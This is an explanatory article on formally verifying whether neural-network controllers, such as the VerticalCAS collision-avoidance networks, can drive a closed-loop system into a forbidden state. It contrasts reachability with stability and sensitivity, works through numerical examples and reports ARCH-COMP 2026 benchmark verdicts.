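# Reachability verification of neural-network controllers: can an agent's outputs lead it into a forbidden state?

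## A neural network in a control loop

Reachability verification is a family of mathematical methods for deciding whether a system can ever enter a state that its designers have ruled out. Here, the system includes a neural network that controls something, such as an aircraft, a car or a small robot. Each of the network's outputs changes the input it receives next, so safety depends on where a whole series of outputs can lead, in any circumstances that the model of the world allows.

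Much of the interest in this question comes from aviation. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that choose their advice from a large table of scores. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, researchers compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 by training neural networks to imitate it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, trace a large body of work on neural-network verification back to that compression. A network's answers are implicit in its weights, so engineers can't read them entry by entry as they can with a table and need other methods to check them.

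### Once round the loop

The controller is the neural network that maps what an agent observes to its next output. The environment is everything the outputs act on, including the agent's body, other agents and disturbances such as wind. In each turn of the loop, the controller receives an observation and computes an output, the environment responds, and the controller receives a new observation.

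Adaptive cruise control is a simple example. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes it among twelve test problems for a friendly competition between verification tools. Every tenth of a second, a network receives the driver's set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed of the two cars. It then outputs an acceleration command. That command stays fixed while both cars keep moving, until the network receives updated inputs.

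A system's state is the set of quantities that, together with the controller and whatever the environment does, determine what can happen next. For the two cars, the state is the position, speed and acceleration of each, six numbers in all. The distance between the cars is not enough, because two cars at the same distance may be moving closer together or farther apart.

A run starts in one of the allowed initial states and produces three records. The trajectory is the series of states the system visits, the output sequence is the series of outputs the controller gives, and the choice sequence is the series of things the environment does where it could have done something else. "Choice" is a technical term here, and it covers gusts of wind and sensor errors as well as a pilot's decisions. A trained network is deterministic, so the initial state and the choice sequence together determine the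 outputs and the trajectory. Accounting for every possible output sequence therefore means accounting for every initial state and every choice sequence.

The forbidden set contains the states that the agent must never enter. In the cruise-control problem, these are all the states in which the gap is smaller than 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, that a safety claim covers. Five seconds of cruise control at ten commands a second is a horizon of 50 steps.

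Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, put one turn of the loop into a single line:

next(x) = { x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε) · δ : ε ∈ E }

Here x is the current state, F(x) is how the state would drift without control, u(x) is the controller's contribution, δ is the length of a step, and ε is a disturbance from the set E of allowed disturbances. The braces indicate that the result is a set of possible next states. Applying the rule repeatedly from all initial states yields the reachable set, which contains every state that some allowed run can visit within the horizon.

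The number of possible next states depends on the kind of environment. In a deterministic environment, each state and output lead to exactly one next state, as in the cruise-control problem, where the car in front brakes in a prescribed way. A nondeterministic environment can respond in several ways, with no probabilities specified. For example, one ARCH-COMP model of a small vehicle adds an error to its acceleration, which can be any amount up to 0.0001. In a stochastic environment, the possible responses have known probabilities. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) assumes three disturbances, each with a probability of one third, when designing a policy for a toy car.

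Even a deterministic environment usually has infinitely many possible runs. In the cruise-control problem, the front car can start anywhere between 90 and 110, so no finite list of runs can cover every starting position.

### Checking the network alone

A common kind of controller is the feed-forward ReLU network. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and replaces any negative result with zero. In symbols, layer i computes

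xᵢ = max(0, Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where Wᵢ is a table of weights and bᵢ a list of constants. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the name of the function max(0, z). The output layer leaves out the replacement with zero. As Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, point out, ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and a network built from it is therefore piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within any one region each output is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With a single input and a single output, the graph would be an unbroken line with kinks in it.

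After training, the weights no longer change, and the network is a fixed function without memory. Any information it uses about earlier steps must be part of its input.

Verifiers can study such a function in isolation by checking whether any input in a specified set produces an output in another specified set. For example, one much-studied property of the ACAS Xu networks requires the network to command a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers call this an open-loop property because it concerns a single execution of the network, whereas a closed-loop property concerns the network and its environment running together. There are separate competitions for each, VNN-COMP for open-loop specifications and the ARCH-COMP category for closed-loop behaviour.

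An open-loop proof shows little about how a network performs over many steps. Whether a commanded turn avoids the other aircraft depends on how fast the network's own aircraft flies, how sharply it can turn and what the network commands a second later. Bak and Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks in closed loop and found near mid-air collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command and an intruder that only flies straight. In one case, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but its own aircraft is so slow that the two meet anyway. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the network's commands steer it back in.

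Conversely, an open-loop check can report a fault even though the closed-loop system is safe. The network may give a very bad output for an input that no allowed run produces.

Many closed-loop methods still use open-loop checks. Julian and Kochenderfer, for example, divide the states into small cells and use an open-loop tool to find every output the network could give within each cell. They then work out separately where those outputs could take the system in one step, and repeat. The open-loop tool cannot determine which inputs the network will receive after the first step, because those depend on the network's earlier outputs and on the environment.

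### Proof, counterexample or neither

A verification attempt can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on the use of formal methods. The ARCH-COMP report labels these outcomes "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

A proof covers every allowed run up to the horizon. A counterexample is a specific run that enters the forbidden set, given by its initial state and choice sequence. Anyone with the model can replay it to confirm the violation. An inconclusive result leaves open whether any allowed run enters the forbidden set. The computer may have run out of time or memory, or the method may have computed an over-approximation, a set that contains all the reachable states and perhaps others, and found that it overlaps the forbidden set.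 The overlap may contain only states that no run visits.

A verification method is sound if it never declares a system safe when its model of that system is unsafe. It is complete if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. It is harder to make a sound method that reaches a verdict often enough to be useful.

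The qualification "relative to its model" matters for Bak and Tran's method, which rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network, leaving a finite number of cases to check. Their soundness theorem applies to the rounded system, and they warn that the original system may be unsafe even when the proof succeeds. Their completeness theorem guarantees that, as the grid is made ever finer, the procedure eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original.

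### The running example: VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS, a small collision-avoidance system, illustrates most of these ideas. Julian and Kochenderfer introduced it as a notional example based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, so results about it don't show whether equipment in service is safe. The version below is the benchmark in the ARCH-COMP report. Its starting conditions and simplified pilot appeared earlier in the work of Akintunde and colleagues.

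Two aircraft are approaching each other. The ownship carries VerticalCAS, and the intruder flies level. A near mid-air collision means that they come within 100 ft of each other vertically and 500 ft horizontally. Four quantities make up the state:

- h, the altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship, in feet (negative when the intruder is below);
- ḣ, the climb rate of the ownship (negative when it is descending);
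- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally;
- adv, the advisory that VerticalCAS issued one second earlier.

The controller consists of nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each has three inputs (h, ḣ and τ), five hidden layers of 20 units and nine outputs, for a total of 1,949 weights and constants per network. Once a second, the controller runs the network for the previous advisory and sends the pilot the advisory with the highest of the nine scores. Because adv is part of the state, each new advisory can depend on the previous one even though the networks have no memory.

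The pilot is part of the environment. An advisory prescribes a direction or a minimum rate of climb or descent, and the pilot decides how hard to accelerate, within limits. The table lists the pilot's options, with g = 32.2 ft/s².

| Advisory | Meaning | Accelerations open to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| COC | Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0, g/8 |
| DNC | Do not climb | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
| DND | Do not descend | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
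| DES1500 | Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
| CL1500 | Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
| SDES1500 | Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | −g/3 |
| SCL1500 | Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | g/3 |
| SDES2500 | Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | −g/3 |
| SCL2500 | Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | g/3 |

The one exception is that the acceleration is zero if an advisory other than COC repeats the previous one and the aircraft already complies with it. The pilot therefore has at most three options at any step and sometimes only one. These options have no probabilities assigned to them, so the environment is nondeterministic.

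With a for the chosen acceleration, and with steps of one second, the next state is

h′ = h − ḣ − a/2  
ḣ′ = ḣ + a  
τ′ = τ − 1  
adv′ = the new advisory

The ARCH-COMP report appears to contain two errors. It gives the advisory rates in feet per second, but 1,500 ft/s is faster than sound. Julian and Kochenderfer use feet per minute, and so does *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which concerns another version of VerticalCAS with a fourth network input for the intruder's climb rate. The report's update rule also increases τ by one each second, although its text describes a countdown and Akintunde and colleagues decrease it.

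Every run begins with the intruder between 129 and 133 ft below the ownship, so h is between −133 and −129 ft. The ownship is descending towards the intruder, with an initial climb rate of −19.5, −22.5, −25.5 or −28.5 ft/s (−19.5 ft/s is a descent of 1,170 ft/min). The aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds, and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict".

The aircraft must stay more than 100 ft apart vertically after each of the first ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses. The forbidden set therefore contains every state with h between −100 and 100, and the horizon is ten steps. A run that violates this requirement brings the aircraft to nearly the same height, but it does not produce a near mid-air collision, because τ is still 15 after the tenth step and at least 15 seconds remain to separate them again.

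For example, take h = −131 ft and ḣ = −19.5 ft/s, and suppose the controller issues CL1500. If the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4, one second later the aircraft is 115.5 ft above the intruder and still descending at 11.5 ft/s. At 7g/24, it is 116.2 ft above and descending at 10.1 ft/s, and at g/3 it is 116.9 ft above and descending at 8.8 ft/s. Each of these three possible states goes back into the networks, which may give a different advisory for each.

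## Reachability, stability and sensitivity compared

VerticalCAS has infinitely many possible runs, so nobody can follow them one at a time. Reachability analysis follows whole sets of states instead.

Engineers also check neural networks for stability and sensitivity. These properties differ from reachability but are easy to confuse with it, because all three bear on whether a system behaves as intended. An agent can drift into the forbidden set even if its controller's output never changes, and it can stay safe forever under a controller whose output changes sharply in response to tiny changes in input.

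### Building the reachable set

Let R(k) be the set of states in which the system can be after exactly k steps. Each set follows from the one before:

R(0) = X₀  
R(k + 1) = { f(s, c(s), w) : s ∈ R(k), w ∈ W(s) }

X₀ is the set of allowed initial states, c(s) is the controller's output in state s, W(s) is the set of choices the environment can make in s, and f gives the next state. R(k + 1) contains every successor of every state in R(k), under every choice the environment could make.

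A state belongs to R(k) exactly when some allowed run visits it at step k. This is true of R(0) by definition. It stays true from step to step, because a run can only arrive at a state from one it occupied a step earlier. The reachable set for a horizon of T steps is the union of R(0), R(1) and so on up to R(T), and the system is safe over that horizon if none of these sets shares a state with the forbidden set F:

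R(k) ∩ F = ∅ for every k from 0 to T

One of the examples that Akintunde and colleagues use is small enough to work through by hand. An agent crosses a frozen lake of nine tiles, numbered row by row from 1 in the top left corner to 9 in the bottom right. Tiles 3 and 7 are holes, and tile 9 is the goal. The ice is slippery, so the agent may move in the direction it chose or in either of the two directions at right angles to it. In one version, the agent chooses down on tile 1, left on tile 2, up on tile 4, right on tiles 5 and 8, and down on tiles 6 and 9. If a slide against the edge of the lake leaves the agent where it is, the sets are:

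| Step k | Tiles in R(k) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 |

R(5) is the same as R(4), and so is every later set, because the same tiles always have the same successors. Neither hole appears in any of the sets, so the agent never falls in, however the ice behaves.

In VerticalCAS the sets are infinite, but they start out with a simple shape. Take the initial states with a climb rate of −19.5 ft/s, where h can be anything from −133 to −129 ft, and suppose the controller issues CL1500 throughout that interval. The pilot's three options turn one line segment into three:

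| Pilot's acceleration | h after one second (ft) | Climb rate (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| g/4 | −117.5 to −113.5 | −11.5 |
| 7g/24 | −118.2 to −114.2 | −10.1 |
| g/3 | −118.9 to −114.9 | −8.8 |

The segments overlap in altitude but share no states, because their climb rates differ. If the controller issued one advisory in part of the interval and another in the rest, each part would produce its own segments.

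These sets contain only the states at whole steps, so a run can enter the forbidden set between two steps even if no R(k) intersects it. Suppose the intruder starts 129.6 ft below the ownship, which is descending at 25.5 ft/s, and the pilot accelerates upwards at g/3 throughout. The vertical gap is 109.5 ft after one second, 100.1 ft after two and 101.4 ft after three, which satisfies the requirement of more than 100 ft. But about 0.4 seconds after the second step, the gap is only 99.3 ft. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) avoids this problem by requiring the reachable states to stay outside the set of erroneous states at every instant of the continuous-time interval [0, τ], whatever the initial state.

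### Some runs and every run

A system is unsafe if even one run reaches a forbidden state. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) therefore defines reachability as the question of whether there is an initial state from which the system is in the target set after some number of steps k. The paper assumes a deterministic environment and puts no limit on k. In a nondeterministic environment, the search must also cover the possible sequences of nondeterministic choices.

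Akintunde and colleagues write their requirements in a logic that distinguishes "there is a path" from "in all paths", where a path is a trajectory. Safety means that all trajectories avoid the forbidden set, so it fails if even one trajectory enters. This is a much weaker condition than every trajectory entering, and an engineer can't tell from a counterexample alone whether all trajectories enter or only some.

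VerticalCAS has initial states of both kinds. Suppose the intruder starts 133 ft below, the ownship is descending at 25.5 ft/s and the controller issues CL1500 every second. If the pilot accelerates at g/4 for two seconds, the aircraft end up 98.1 ft apart, inside the forbidden set. If the pilot keeps accelerating at g/3, the gap at the end of a step is never less than 103.5 ft. Because the model allows the pilot to choose either acceleration, this initial state is unsafe under that advisory.

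If the ownship starts out descending at 28.5 ft/s, the aircraft are at most 97.5 ft apart after two seconds, even with the largest initial gap (133 ft) and the strongest upward acceleration in the model (g/3). Every run that starts at this rate enters the forbidden set, whatever the network, because no advisory lets the pilot accelerate harder. At 25.5 ft/s, the same is true of runs that start with a gap of less than about 129.5 ft. A counterexample from one of these initial states is genuine, but it shows a flaw in the benchmark's starting conditions, not in the controller.

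*HJ reachability*, a set of online notes on a related family of methods in control theory, defines an "avoid set" of initial states from which the system ends in the target whatever controls are applied. Computing this set means considering all possible controls, whereas verification fixes the controller and considers everything the environment could do.

Reaching a goal is a different requirement from avoiding a forbidden set, which a robot that never moved would often satisfy. On the frozen lake, the agent can get from tile 1 to the goal in four steps, through tiles 2, 5 and 6. It can also slip sideways against the edge at every step and stay on tile 1. Every run avoids the holes and some runs reach the goal, but no number of steps guarantees that every run has reached it. Akintunde and colleagues therefore state two specifications, one for avoiding the holes during the first k steps and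 another that also requires the agent to be on the goal tile at step k. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) uses a "reach-avoid" specification, which combines a safety property with a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. The agent must avoid a set of obstacles and reach a goal region within a bounded time.

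The two requirements also call for different tests on the computed sets. According to the book chapter *Safety and Reachability Verification*, a verifier confirms that a system reaches its target by checking that the over-approximation lies entirely inside the target set, and confirms safety by checking that it lies entirely outside the forbidden set. A partial overlap proves neither. On the frozen lake, R(4) contains the goal tile but also six others, so the agent may be on one of those instead.

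### What ISO/IEC means by the three words

The standard on formal methods that ISO/IEC published in 2023 defines all three terms:

- Stability is the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed".
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output "varies when its inputs are changed".
- Reachability describes whether an AI agent can reach a set of states in a given environment.

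These definitions of stability and sensitivity concern only the network and do not refer to an environment, to time or to a second execution of the network. The definition of reachability includes both an agent and an environment. Reachability was a late addition and had no entry in the draft that ISO/IEC circulated in 2022.

Taken literally, the definitions make stability and sensitivity opposite ends of one scale, but the notes beneath them distinguish the two by the kind of input change. A stable network does not respond to noise. According to the published note on sensitivity, a more sensitive network is "less likely" to respond to informative changes, which contradicts the definition above it. This is probably an editing error, since the 2022 draft described sensitivity as responding to informative changes.

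A later ISO/IEC draft, written in December 2025 for the part of the series on statistical methods, defines stability more narrowly as an AI system's ability to "produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Under this definition, someone must state which perturbations count, but it still concerns only the outputs and not the states they lead to. The draft may still change.

The 2023 standard recommends a stability criterion for decisions such as classification, where the developer knows in advance that similar inputs should get the same answer. For example, a picture of a car still shows a car when rotated by a few degrees. With a stability property, the developer can check whether the variation in the output stays below a threshold, or how large a domain can be before the network stops being stable on it. In both cases, the criterion has to hold throughout a domain of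 inputs, not only for the examples in a test set.

Output stability suits controllers less well, because a controller with perfect output stability over all its inputs would always give the same command. VerticalCAS, for example, has to switch between "clear of conflict" and "climb" at some point, and at that boundary a difference of a fraction of a foot can change the advisory.

ISO/IEC also advises against using stability properties on chaotic systems, where they are "not relevant", although it allows developers to use them to compare networks. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they are as large as they can get, but a reachability question can still have a simple answer. Under the rule x′ = 4x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos, two runs that start a millionth apart typically look nothing alike after about twenty steps. Yet whenever x is between 0 and 1, the next value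 is too, so no run that starts in this interval ever leaves it.

### Stability in Lyapunov's sense

Control engineers usually use "stability" in a different sense, which goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov and concerns an equilibrium, a state in which the closed-loop system would remain if it started there exactly. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every run starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, runs that start close enough converge to it. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on verifying controllers, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) define the equilibrium's region of attraction as the set of all initial states from which runs converge to it.

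| Property | What it concerns | Time span | What someone compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output stability and sensitivity | The network alone | One execution | Outputs for different inputs |
| Lyapunov stability | The closed loop near an equilibrium | Unlimited | A run's distance from the equilibrium at the start and later |
| Reachability | The closed loop from given initial states | Up to the horizon | The states visited and the forbidden set |

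Lyapunov stability is closer to reachability than output stability is, because it concerns whole trajectories. But a reachability problem fixes the initial states and the forbidden set in advance, whereas Lyapunov stability guarantees only that some δ exists for each ε. This δ may be much smaller than the region in which the agent starts.

### Four small systems

The following systems have no environment choices, so each initial state has exactly one run. They are about as simple as closed loops can be, so we can see exactly where reachability, stability and sensitivity differ.

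#### A constant output that leads to the forbidden set

Let the state be a single number x with the rule

x′ = 1.1x + u

where u is the controller's output, and let the forbidden set be x ≥ 2. The controller always outputs u = 0. Its sensitivity is zero and its output stability is perfect, on every domain and against every perturbation.

From x = 1, the state grows by 10% at each step. It is 1.95 after seven steps and 2.14 after eight, so it enters the forbidden set at step 8. This controller would have received the best possible result on an open-loop stability check.

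The controller u = −0.2x fixes this. The rule becomes x′ = 0.9x, so from x = 1 the state shrinks towards zero. The system is safe because this controller is more sensitive to the state than the constant one.

#### A very sensitive controller that is safe

Now take

x′ = x + 0.1u, with u = −1000x clipped to the range from −1 to 1

Clipping means replacing any value below −1 with −1 and any value above 1 with 1. A ReLU network with just two hidden units can compute this exactly:

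u = max(0, 1 − 1000x) − max(0, −1 − 1000x) − 1

Near zero, the output changes a thousand times as fast as the input. Moving x from −0.001 to 0.001 takes the output across its full range, from 1 to −1.

The origin, x = 0, is an equilibrium, but it isn't Lyapunov stable. For |x| < 0.001 the clipping has no effect, and the rule becomes x′ = −99x, so each step multiplies the distance from zero by 99. A run that starts at 0.00001 goes to −0.00099 and then to 0.09801. After that it alternates forever between −0.00199 and 0.09801.

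The forbidden set is everything outside the interval [−1, 1]. If |x| is at least 0.001, the controller pushes at full strength and moves the state 0.1 towards zero, possibly overshooting it by less than 0.1. If |x| is below 0.001, the next state is within 0.099 of zero. Every state in [−1, 1] therefore moves to a state in [−0.9, 0.9], so no run that starts in [−1, 1] leaves it. The reachable sets also shrink, and after ten steps every such run is within 0.099 of zero and stays there.

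An engineer might still reject this controller, since an actuator that switches direction at every step could wear out or waste energy. Limits on wear and energy use would be separate requirements. The claim about the forbidden set holds for every initial state in the interval and for unlimited time.

#### A stable equilibrium with an unsafe detour

For the third system, the state consists of two numbers:

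x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 5x₂  
x₂′ = x₂ + u, with u = −0.5x₂

The second line simplifies to x₂′ = 0.5x₂. The controller has low sensitivity, since its output changes by half as much as its input. The origin is asymptotically stable, and every run converges to it. The forbidden set is x₁ ≥ 4.

From x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the run goes as follows:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 |
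| 3 | 3.75 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.001 |

The run enters the forbidden set at the first step and leaves it at the third. While x₂ is shrinking, each step adds five times its value to x₁, which takes time to decay. After k steps, x₁ is 10k/2ᵏ, which rises to 5 before falling towards zero.

This is consistent with Lyapunov stability. When x₁ starts at 0, it peaks at five times the initial x₂, so it stays below 4 whenever x₂ starts between 0 and 0.8. The definition requires only that such a margin exist, and x₂ = 1 lies outside it.

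The example also shows why safety has to cover every step up to the horizon. At step 10, the run is far from the forbidden set, so a check of R(10) alone would miss the earlier violation. *HJ reachability* likewise distinguishes being in a target at the final time from entering it at any moment up to then. Its notes use "tube" for the sets that cover the whole period.

#### A true bound that is useless

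Sensitivity can also describe the whole loop instead of the network alone. Suppose engineers have proved that one step never increases the distance between two states by a factor of more than 1.5. After k steps, the factor is at most 1.5ᵏ, which is about 3,325 for 20 steps. If a sensor measures the initial state to within 0.01, the bound guarantees only that the state at step 20 is within about 33 units of its expected position. If the forbidden set is five units from that position, the bound can't rule out a violation.

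The actual error may be tiny. In the system

x₁′ = 1.5x₂  
x₂′ = 0.5x₁

a single step can stretch a distance by 1.5, so the bound is correct and no smaller factor would do for one step. But a stretch in one step always meets a contraction in the next. Two steps multiply each number by 0.75, and 20 steps multiply it by about 0.056. An initial error of 0.01 becomes an error of less than 0.0006, while the bound allows 33.

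In the system x′ = 1.5x, by contrast, the error actually grows by a factor of 3,325. Both systems have the same per-step factor, so an engineer can't distinguish them by that factor alone.

A better measure of distance sometimes helps. If we multiply x₂ by the square root of 3 before measuring distances in the two-number system, the factor for each step falls from 1.5 to 0.866. Over 20 steps, this bound shrinks by the correct factor, 0.056. Control theorists call a system contracting when the distance between any two of its runs shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a test for contraction that lets the distance measure vary from state to state. Anyone using the test has to find a suitable measure, and none exists for a system such as x′ = 1.5x.

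### How the properties help one another

Although none of these properties can replace reachability, methods for proving safety use them constantly. A verifier must determine how far the controller's output can vary over a set of states before it can work out where those states lead. The cell-by-cell method of Julian and Kochenderfer treats every advisory found in a cell as possible at every point of that cell. This covers everything the real network can do, plus some behaviour it lacks. Li and colleagues describe a tool that bounds a full cycle of the control loop at once, producing a box that contains every possible next state. Repeating the calculation from each new box encloses the later sets of states.

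Bounds for a small region are much more useful here than a single figure for the whole network. For states between 0.4 and 0.6 in the system with the clipped controller, the worst-case sensitivity of 1,000, applied around the middle of the interval, allows outputs from −101 to 99, and so next states from −9.7 to 10.5. But the output is always −1 in this interval, and a verifier that finds this local bound gets the exact set of next states, from 0.3 to 0.5.

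Output stability can save work in the same way. The three segments in the VerticalCAS calculation depended on the assumption that the controller issues CL1500 for every h between −133 and −129 ft. An open-loop proof that the advisory is constant on that interval would justify treating it as one case. Reachability results can also narrow a sensitivity analysis. Once a verifier has enclosed the reachable set, engineers know which inputs the network can receive and can ignore its sensitivity at all other inputs.

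A proof of Lyapunov stability can supply a safe set. Such a proof commonly uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step. For the system with the unsafe detour, one such function is

V = x₁² + 50x₂²

V decreases along every run, so if it starts below 16 it stays below 16, and x₁ can't reach 4 without V reaching 16. The states with V < 16 therefore form an invariant, a set that no allowed step can leave, and this set lies outside the forbidden set. This guarantee doesn't cover the start at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where V is 50. It also doesn't cover the start at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.7, where V is 24.5, although x₁ never rises above 3.5 on that run.

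## How the environment is modelled

Every reachable set depends on W(s), the set of choices open to the environment in state s, which engineers define. A verdict therefore applies to the network combined with a particular environment model. Two teams can correctly analyse the same network and reach opposite verdicts because one allowed an environment behaviour that the other ruled out.

Giving the environment more choices adds possible runs and never removes any. A counterexample therefore remains valid when engineers add choices to the model. A safety proof still holds when they remove choices, but may fail when they add them.

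### A tree of runs

Akintunde and colleagues describe a nondeterministic environment by a function that takes the current state s and the agent's output u and returns a set of successors:

t(s, u) = { s₁, s₂, …, s_b }

The number b is the largest number of successors any state can have. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and 3 in VerticalCAS, where each successor corresponds to one of the pilot's accelerations.

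The runs from a single initial state form a tree. The initial state is the root, each state branches into its successors, and a run is one path from the root. With three successors at every step, there are 27 paths after three steps and 59,049 after ten. VerticalCAS usually has fewer, since some advisories leave the pilot only one option.

Suppose the intruder starts 129 ft below, the ownship is descending at 22.5 ft/s and the controller issues CL1500 every second. The pilot can then accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3. This table gives the vertical gap in feet after three seconds for the nine paths that begin with g/4:

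| Second acceleration | Third is g/4 | Third is 7g/24 | Third is g/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g/4 | 97.7 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| 7g/24 | 99.7 | 100.4 | 101.1 |
| g/3 | 101.8 | 102.4 | 103.1 |

Four of these paths enter the forbidden set, where the gap is 100 ft or less. On the other 18 paths, the pilot starts with a stronger acceleration and the gap after three seconds is at least 101.1 ft. No path is in the forbidden set after one or two seconds, and the aircraft are moving apart from the fourth second onwards. So 4 of the 27 three-step paths are unsafe.

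### Fixed rules, worst cases and probabilities

A fixed rule selects one acceleration in each state, which reduces the tree to a single path, so the probability of reaching the forbidden set is either 0 or 1. The probability is 0 if the pilot always accelerates at 7g/24, which keeps the gap at or above 102.8 ft, and 1 if the pilot always accelerates at g/4.

In a worst-case analysis, the initial state is safe only if every path in the tree is safe. Here four paths are unsafe, so the initial state is unsafe.

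A stochastic model also keeps the whole tree but gives each branch a probability. Let P(s, k) be the probability of entering the forbidden set F within k more steps from state s. Then

P(s, k) = 1 if s is in F  
P(s, 0) = 0 if s is not in F  
P(s, k) = Σ p(w | s) · P(f(s, c(s), w), k − 1) otherwise

where the sum runs over the environment's choices w, and p(w | s) is the probability of choice w in state s. The calculation starts from the ends of the tree and works back to the root.

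If the pilot picks each of the three accelerations with probability one third, independently each second, the probability of entering the forbidden set is 1 after two choices of g/4, one third after g/4 and then 7g/24, and zero after g/4 and then g/3. The probability after a first choice of g/4 is the average of these three, 4/9. A stronger first choice leads to no violation, so the probability at the root is one third of 4/9, or about 0.148. If the pilot instead picks the middle acceleration with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the probability at the root is 0.018.

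A nondeterministic model doesn't specify how often the environment makes each choice, so it doesn't determine a single probability of entering the forbidden set. Each strategy for making the choices gives its own probability, and analysts take the maximum over all strategies, including those that depend on the current state or choose at random. If the model itself has no random events, this maximum is 1 when some run enters the forbidden set, because one strategy is to follow that run, and 0 otherwise. Choosing at random can't raise the maximum, because it gives an average of the probabilities from non-random strategies, and an average is never larger than the largest number in it.

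Many models combine choice and chance. The general rule is to average over the random outcomes and take the maximum over the choices:

P_max(s, k) = max over choices w of Σ p(o | s, w) · P_max(next state, k − 1)

Here o is a random outcome, and the next state depends on both w and o. The same rule works if random outcomes alternate with unknown choices. For example, suppose the pilot's first acceleration is random, with equal odds, but nothing is known about the next two. If the first is g/4, the maximum probability of reaching a forbidden state is 1, because the pilot could choose g/4 again. After a stronger first acceleration, it is 0. The maximum at the root is therefore one third.

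| How the model treats the pilot | Probability of entering the forbidden set |
|---|---|
| Always 7g/24 | 0 |
| Always g/4 | 1 |
| Any acceleration, no probabilities | Maximum 1 |
| All three equally likely | 0.148 |
| 7g/24 with probability 0.8, the others 0.1 each | 0.018 |
| First acceleration random, later ones unspecified | Maximum 0.333 |

All six rows describe the same controller and the same initial state. They don't account for uncertainty about the starting altitude, which also has no probabilities assigned to it. If the intruder starts 133 ft below, even a pilot who always chooses g/4 keeps a gap of at least 101.7 ft, and all the entries become 0. A single figure for the whole range of starting altitudes has to be the largest of the figures for the individual altitudes.

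The probability of failure also depends on the horizon. A system with an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each step has about a 63% chance of failing at some point in 1,000 steps.

### The VerticalCAS verdicts in 2026

The VerticalCAS specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose. Some tools can't account for all these choices efficiently, so Sasaki and colleagues let them use a fixed rule instead. Under the "middle" rule, the pilot always takes the middle acceleration. Under the "worst" rule, the pilot takes the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder.

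Two tools, CORA from the Technical University of Munich and CROWN-Reach from the University of Illinois, ran both rules. They gave the same result in all eight cases and took less than half a second for each.

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | "Middle" rule | "Worst" rule |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 | Verified | Falsified |
| −25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| −28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

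A third tool, JuliaReach, ran only the "middle" rule and got the same four verdicts.

For the cases it verified, CROWN-Reach enclosed the set of possible states at each step, bounded the network's nine scores over that set and confirmed that only one advisory could be selected. With a single advisory and a fixed rule, every state in the set moves in the same way. CROWN-Reach falsified the other cases by random simulation.

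At −22.5, the two rules lead to different verdicts for the same network. Under a constant CL1500 advisory, the accelerations they select differ by only g/24, or about 1.3 ft/s², but this reduces the smallest gap from 102.8 ft to 97.7 ft.

A falsified verdict under either rule also falsifies the full specification, because the pilot in the model is free to follow that rule. The full specification therefore fails at −22.5, −25.5 and −28.5. At −28.5, as shown earlier, it would fail with any network. The proof at −22.5 shows only that the aircraft stay far enough apart if the pilot always takes the middle acceleration.

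At −19.5, both rules yield a proof, but these proofs cover at most two paths through the tree from each starting altitude. The "worst" rule may miss more dangerous paths because it looks only one second ahead. A pilot who moves closer now may trigger a stronger advisory a second later and end up safer than one who began more cautiously. Checking one worst-case sequence is enough only under special conditions, which must themselves be proved.

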